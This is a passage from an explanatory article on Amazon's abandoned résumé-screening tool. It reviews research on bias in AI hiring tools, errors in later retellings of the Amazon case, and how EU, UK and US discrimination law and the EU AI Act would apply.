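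Either cause could make a language model's bias differ from the bias of a model trained on one company's applicants, as Amazon's was. If an employer trained a language model further on its own biased hiring decisions, the model could also acquire that bias. The experiment could not have detected the best-known fault in Amazon's model, because the experiment's résumés listed only work, education and skills and would not have included a phrase like "women's chess club captain".

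Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, used real applicants instead. They work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and compared nine language models with the company's own product, Match Score. The test set had about 10,000 candidate–job pairs, and the researchers removed names and other identifying details from the résumés. They counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above the model's median.

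Fairness here meant the impact ratio, the selection rate of the less favored group divided by that of the more favored one. US agencies commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The language models' ratios for men and women ranged from 0.85 to 0.997. GPT-4o selected almost equal shares of men and women, while Llama 4 Maverick selected 55.8% of men and 51.8% of women. Match Score, which Eightfold trained on hiring data with safeguards against bias, selected 64.2% of women and 59.9% of men, a ratio of 0.93.

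Racial gaps were wider, with the language models' lowest ratios between racial groups ranging from 0.64 to 0.81, compared with 0.96 for Match Score. Match Score was also better at predicting which candidates had reached an on-site interview or a later stage. Eightfold has a commercial interest in these results, and if employers saw Match Score's ratings when they made their decisions, its accuracy would partly reflect its own influence on those decisions. Unlike An and colleagues, the researchers did not compare identical résumés, so some of the gaps may reflect differences in experience.

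A model can also look fair because it barely evaluates the candidates. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested 13 versions of eight AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Each version scored three fictitious résumés, which carried 18 different names or none. The direction of the bias depended on the model and the job. For a human resources job, one version of Mistral's LeChat scored the résumé 6.3 points lower with a white man's name than with no name, and 2.4 points lower with a white woman's. For a senior job in fraud prevention, Perplexity raised the score by 9 points for Hispanic men's names and by 3.3 points for Hispanic women's.

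Adding names from any group did not change Grok 3's average scores for the finance and human resources résumés. But when Webster submitted all three résumés for the human resources job, Grok gave the human resources résumé 92, the fraud manager's 92 and the finance manager's 89. GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24. Grok's apparent neutrality was therefore of little value, because it could not distinguish relevant experience from irrelevant experience. Amazon's models, whose results were nearly random, were reportedly not neutral either.

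### Game-based assessments at 156 employers

The largest study of hiring software in use concerns pymetrics, a company that had applicants play online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who played more like the employees. Amazon's software may have been biased because it similarly favored people who resembled past hires. However, the pymetrics games did not involve résumé text, and the company tried to remove group differences from each model before clients used it.

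Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. They checked each position separately and counted it as showing adverse impact if the software recommended a group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favored group and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. For those positions, they then calculated a shortfall, the number of additional applications from the group that the software would have recommended if it had recommended the group at the same rate as the most favored one.

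| Group | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.75% | 0.56% | 1,218 |
| Men | 0.10% | 0.02% | 49 |
| Black applicants | 10.62% | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian applicants | 5.32% | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic applicants | 0.80% | 1.56% | 647 |
| White applicants | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1,519 |

Adverse impact against women as a whole was rare, but when the researchers compared groups defined by both race and sex, 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against them, compared with less than 1% of white women's.

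Earlier research by pymetrics staff had found no such problem. Webster reports that it covered about 400,000 candidates and found impact ratios of 0.93 for Black applicants compared with white applicants and 0.98 for women compared with men. Bommasani and colleagues also found no ratio below 0.8 when they pooled all their data. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

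Pooling hides disparities because a gap at one position can offset an opposite gap at another. Suppose one position recommends 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, while another recommends 50% and 60%. If each group sends equal numbers of applications to both, the pooled rates are 55% and 50%, for a ratio of 0.91. The ratio at the first position alone is 0.67.

Likewise, a single comparison of men and women across all 500 of Amazon's models might have looked acceptable even if the models for engineers were strongly biased.

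The pymetrics study did not measure how well applicants would have done the jobs, so it cannot show whether the gaps reflected differences in ability. About half of the applicants did not report their sex, and about 60% did not report their race. The researchers think this missing data led them to underestimate the racial disparities, partly because they left out positions where too few applicants reported their race.

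### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

The studies that measured both race and sex often found more serious problems with race than with sex. Li and colleagues' first model selected more women but fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, and the language models that An and colleagues tested mostly marked down Black men while favoring women. Eightfold's comparison and the pymetrics data show the same pattern. A tool that avoids the bias against women found in Amazon's may therefore still discriminate by race, or against women of a particular race.

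The evidence conflicts most on how language models respond to women's names. An and colleagues found an advantage for women in every model they tested, but Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reports a bias toward names that sound male. *FAIRE* (2025), which tested five models, found small gaps in both directions. The choice of model, job and instructions can all affect the result, so these tests don't establish a general direction of bias. The tests used models from 2025 or earlier, though Webster cites more recent audits in which newer models were still biased.

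Other apparent conflicts arise because the researchers made different comparisons. An and colleagues compared identical résumés, Bommasani and colleagues compared real groups of applicants, and Cowgill compared software with recruiters. The same software could score a woman slightly higher than a man with an identical résumé, select fewer women overall because their work histories differed, and still select more women than the recruiters it replaced did.

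Four of these studies (Cowgill's, Li and colleagues', Eightfold's and the pymetrics study) compared results for men and women from models trained on employers' own hiring or staff records. None found that women were at a general disadvantage. This is some evidence that bias like Amazon's is not inevitable, but the sample probably leans toward less biased systems. Eightfold and pymetrics had both designed their models to limit bias, and companies whose software works well have more reason to let researchers study it. Any company that quietly abandoned biased software, as Amazon did, would be missing from this research.

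## How the case has been retold and used in law and policy

Writers in many fields use Amazon's software as a standard example of AI that learned to discriminate. It appears in a White House policy document, in law journals and in an introduction to AI for doctors, and Weerts and colleagues call it a "commonly cited example" of algorithmic bias. Many of these accounts differ from the Reuters article, usually by making the software sound more widely used or more drastic than the sources described. A few of the errors change what a reader would conclude from the case.

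### Errors in the retellings

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a non-binding set of principles for automated systems. Without naming Amazon, it describes a hiring tool that learned the features of a company's mostly male employees and "rejected women applicants". Dastin reported that the software gave some résumés lower scores, and none of the sources said that it rejected anyone. The word "rejected" makes a fault that engineers found in an experiment sound like harm done to particular women. The *Blueprint* also says that the tool penalized résumés containing "women's" in its ranking, which agrees with Reuters.

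The change from applicants to employees implies a different cause and a different remedy. If the software looked for people who resembled employees, having more women on the staff would help, but adding women to the data would not help if it had learned from unequal hiring rates.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also advised developers to test for proxies and remove any they find. Amazon's engineers reportedly tried to do this for the terms they knew about, but it is doubtful that they succeeded. On the page that describes the hiring tool, the office also noted that bias testing had led some companies to change products or not launch them. If Amazon's denial that recruiters used the tool is accurate, the tool could have served as another example.

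In *Automating Discrimination*, a 2022 article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, Andrews and Bucher write that Amazon's engineers gave up "after 500 attempts". Dastin's Reuters article reported 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, so the number is not a count of failures. The difference matters because 500 failed attempts would be strong evidence that engineers cannot remove bias from such software, while the Reuters article supports only the weaker claim that Amazon edited some terms and that insiders doubted the result.

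Andrews and Bucher also say the software rejected anyone who used the term "women" anywhere or who had gone to an all-women's college. The Reuters sources said only that it gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's" and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. Andrews and Bucher cite Cowgill's study of résumé screening to support their point that AI replicates the biases in its data. Cowgill's theory allows for software that copies recruiters' bias, but in the field experiment the software increased the hiring of women.

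Other writers say that Amazon "stopped using" the tool, which implies that recruiters had used it, a point still in dispute. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* has the phrase in its title, and *A short guide for medical professionals in the era of artificial intelligence* says that Amazon's human resources department "had to stop using" the tool. Goodman also wrote that Amazon stopped using it, and that the company cancelled the project "just a year later". The work may have continued for more than a year after Amazon discovered the bias, in which case Goodman's date makes the company look quicker to act than it was.

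Goodman raised race as a further risk of software that reads résumés, because zip codes, languages and membership in a Black student union can all indicate an applicant's race. The worry is reasonable, but the Reuters article did not report any racial bias in Amazon's tool.

### Whether software hides bias or exposes it

Goodman, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that hiring tools launder human bias through software. Someone has to decide which people count as good employees, and the software then looks for applicants like them. If that judgment was biased, the software's scores will be biased too, even though they appear objective. A woman who never gets an interview usually can't identify the policy that kept her out, so lawsuits over a failure to hire are very rare. Vendors say they test for bias, but their software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check. Goodman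 therefore wanted regulators to examine the software itself, along with the applicant pools and hiring outcomes of companies that use it.

In some studies, software selected more women than recruiters had, which shows that a tool trained on human decisions does not always reproduce the bias in them. Goodman's point about secrecy applies even to a fair tool, since an applicant would know no more about it than about a biased one.

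*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) starts from the same difficulty of proof but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. A manager accused of discrimination may lie about why one candidate seemed better than another, or may not know. With software, an investigator can find out what outcome the builders chose to predict and what data they used. The investigator can also change one detail of an application, run it again and see whether the score changes, without needing to understand the code.

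Kleinberg and colleagues add the condition that companies must store the training data and every other component of the system, and make them available for examination. They warn that discrimination could become even harder to detect without such rules.

Applying their argument to Amazon is an inference, but the facts fit well. Amazon found that the software marked down résumés for a particular word and for two colleges. A recruiter with the same habit might never have noticed it, and nobody could have rerun that recruiter's past decisions with the word taken out.

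Only Amazon could inspect the tool for bias, however. The public learned of the fault only through a leak, and outsiders have never examined the models or the data. Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination at work*, calls it a paradox that automation can make discriminatory criteria easier to trace, yet the secrecy around automated systems is the main obstacle to challenging them in court. The Amazon case supports both Goodman's argument and that of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the software made the bias visible, but only to the company.

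### The software under European law

No applicant is known to have sued Amazon over the software. Weerts and colleagues explore how a court might treat it by setting aside the company's denial and imagining that an employer had used it in the European Union.

EU law divides discrimination into two types. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favorably because of a protected characteristic such as sex. It does not require intent, and an employer can justify it only under a few narrow exceptions. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. It is lawful if the rule serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. For example, a police force that refuses applicants shorter than 1.70 meters discriminates indirectly against women unless it can justify the rule.

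Direct discrimination under EU law could apply to Amazon's software, even though it reportedly penalized words and colleges rather than sex itself. In the Dekker case of 1990, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an employer had directly discriminated against a woman by refusing to hire her because she was pregnant. Pregnancy is different from sex, but the two are "inextricably linked". A proxy that is close enough to a protected characteristic therefore counts as the characteristic itself.

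#### How close a proxy must be

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) write in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that a claimant must show both that the proxy is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic and that the software's use of it led to less favorable treatment.

UK discrimination law developed alongside the EU's. To decide whether a criterion directly discriminates, UK courts ask whether everyone it disadvantages has the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people over the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay. The policy did not affect most men, but everyone who lost out because of the difference in ages was a man, so it was direct discrimination.

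Attendance at a women's college may well pass this test. Most women never attend one, but that is no more of an obstacle than the fact that most men were not between 60 and 64. If either of Amazon's two unnamed colleges had admitted some men, the match would not be exact. A claimant might then have to rely on a combination of facts, such as having attended the college before it admitted men. Courts have not settled how far they will accept proxies built from several facts.

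The EU court has sometimes accepted a looser link between a rule and a protected characteristic. In a case about workplace dress codes, it held that a ban on large religious, political or philosophical symbols could be direct discrimination on grounds of religion, even though some people wear such symbols for political reasons. But in another case it refused to treat country of birth as inseparable from ethnic origin. Kelly-Lyth argues that software that scores a girls' school lower than a boys' school discriminates directly, and cites the Reuters report as an analogy. On this argument, a company whose paper form deducted five points for attending a girls' school would be liable whatever the person adding up the points was thinking, and Kelly-Lyth sees no reason to treat software differently.

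The word "women's" is a harder case than the colleges. A phrase like "women's chess club captain" nearly always describes a woman, but a man may have coached a women's team or taken a course in women's studies. If the software penalized him too, penalizing the word would fail the strict UK test, though it might still satisfy the EU court.

Once a court accepts the link, the proxy must have had a significant influence on the worse treatment, but it need not have been the only or main cause. Weerts and colleagues (2024) expect that with software, the worse treatment will usually be a lower score and its consequences. A claimant would therefore not need to show that the software had rejected her outright, but she would need to know how much the college or the word had lowered her score, which the Reuters sources did not say.

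#### Verbs and past bias

Verbs such as "executed" are much further from meeting the Dekker test, because many women use them and many men don't. A court would probably treat a preference for them as indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022), Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that lawyers rely too heavily on that category for software. Human decisions can be directly discriminatory even when the bias is unconscious. In Kelly-Lyth's summary of their argument, software that prefers one group's traits because biased people favored that group in the past is equivalent, and the law should treat it the same way.

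On this view, whether the preference of Amazon's models for certain verbs was direct or indirect discrimination would depend on its cause. It could be direct if the models had learned managers' bias, but would more likely be indirect if they had learned a real difference among applicants. Hiring records alone cannot show which they learned. Courts have not adopted a clear test for this kind of case, so the argument about the colleges is stronger.

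#### Accuracy as a defense

The type of discrimination decides whether an employer can defend a biased tool by showing that it works. If a court treated the penalties as indirect discrimination, the employer could argue that it wanted good engineers and that the software predicted who they were. In their 2023 paper, Weerts and colleagues accept that the software's accuracy on test data might satisfy a court. If the discrimination was direct, accuracy would not be a defence. The EU court has ruled that insurers may not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims.

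Accuracy may be a weak defense even where the law allows it. Kelly-Lyth imagines a tool whose favored applicants go on to earn good reviews and quick promotions. If the managers who write the reviews prefer men, the tool is accurate only at predicting their preferences. Courts could require the employer to explain why the traits the tool rewards matter for the job. The employer would also have to use a less biased tool if it could reasonably obtain an equally accurate one. An employer using Amazon's software would have had particular trouble defending it as accurate, because Reuters's sources described its results as close to random.

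An employer might do better to argue that its software was less biased than its managers. Kelly-Lyth thinks this could justify indirect discrimination, even if women scored lower than men on average. A comparison with human recruiters, like Cowgill's, could help an employer defend software that preferred certain verbs. It would not excuse a penalty for attending a women's college if that was direct discrimination.

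Direct and indirect discrimination also require different evidence of harm. In an invented example, a company receives applications from 1,000 women, 200 of whom have "women's" on their résumés. Its software recommends none of those 200, but 10% of the other women and 10% of the men. Overall, it recommends 8% of women, or 0.8 times the men's rate. If the penalty on the word is direct discrimination, any of the 200 could complain. A claim of indirect discrimination would depend on whether a court considered the overall gap large enough.

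EU law sets no fixed threshold for that gap. In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a requirement of two years' employment, and the court did not think the women's share was considerably smaller. A claimant needs only enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, and the employer must then disprove it. An employer's refusal to explain its system can count toward that presumption, but applicants who don't know about the software are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

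### US law and the Workday case

In the United States, the natural claim against software like Amazon's would be disparate impact under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. As Goodman explained, software that disproportionately screens out women can be illegal under this rule even if nobody intended to discriminate. An employer can defend the practice by showing that the job requires it. According to Kelly-Lyth, the legal scholar Michael Selmi doubts that a US court would accept an unexplained correlation with success at work as a defense, particularly if the software may have learned from biased data.

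Disparate treatment, the closest US equivalent of direct discrimination, is narrower than the EU concept because it requires intent or an explicit classification by sex. Weerts and colleagues (2024) report that most scholars think a company can avoid disparate treatment by leaving sex out of the model, unless it chose other inputs in order to disadvantage women. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* takes a broader view. Suppose women are more likely than men to leave a job within five years, and hiring software prefers men for that reason. On this view, that can be disparate treatment even if nobody gave the software the applicants' sex.

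Unlike the Amazon case, *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in California, has actual claimants. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. On May 16, 2025, the court provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 a judge also let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

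The parties are still disputing whether applicants can sue as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes two court filings Workday made on November 10, 2026. In one, the company opposed nationwide classes of applicants alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination, saying these classes could include millions of people. In the other, it asked the judge to break up the existing group suing over age discrimination. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the hearing on this request is set for March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, the group's members would have to sue individually. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

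Workday's defense depends partly on responsibility being divided among companies, whereas Amazon built its software for its own hiring. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue, using different training data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. One feature, Fetch, finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. As with the search function of Amazon's software, people may never know that Fetch passed them over.

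To belong to the group bringing age claims against Workday, a person must show that the company's AI "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence that it did. Women who applied to Amazon between 2014 and 2017 would have faced the same difficulty, because nobody has identified any applicant its software scored.

Employers are less able than vendors to disclaim responsibility. Kelly-Lyth argues that under EU law an employer should be liable for discriminatory hiring decisions whether it built the software or bought it. According to Mills, a Connecticut law that took effect on October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

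### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the bloc's main law on artificial intelligence, will require companies to manage the risks of hiring software whether or not an applicant complains. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The new date for high-risk systems listed in the law's Annex III is December 2, 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, confirms that these systems include employment screening. The amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

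The duties include a mandatory system for managing risk. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act also required training data to be examined for possible biases, and a 2022 draft from the member states called for data that was relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible. If biased hiring decisions caused the fault in Amazon's software, requiring representative data would not have been enough to prevent it. A bias examination might have found the penalty on the word "women's", but Amazon had already found it without such a law and had difficulty knowing what else the models had learned.

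The postponement of the AI Act's duties for hiring systems does not affect discrimination law, which already covers decisions that employers make with software. An employer that used Amazon's software in the EU today could face a discrimination claim for marking down graduates of women's colleges, more than a year before those duties begin.
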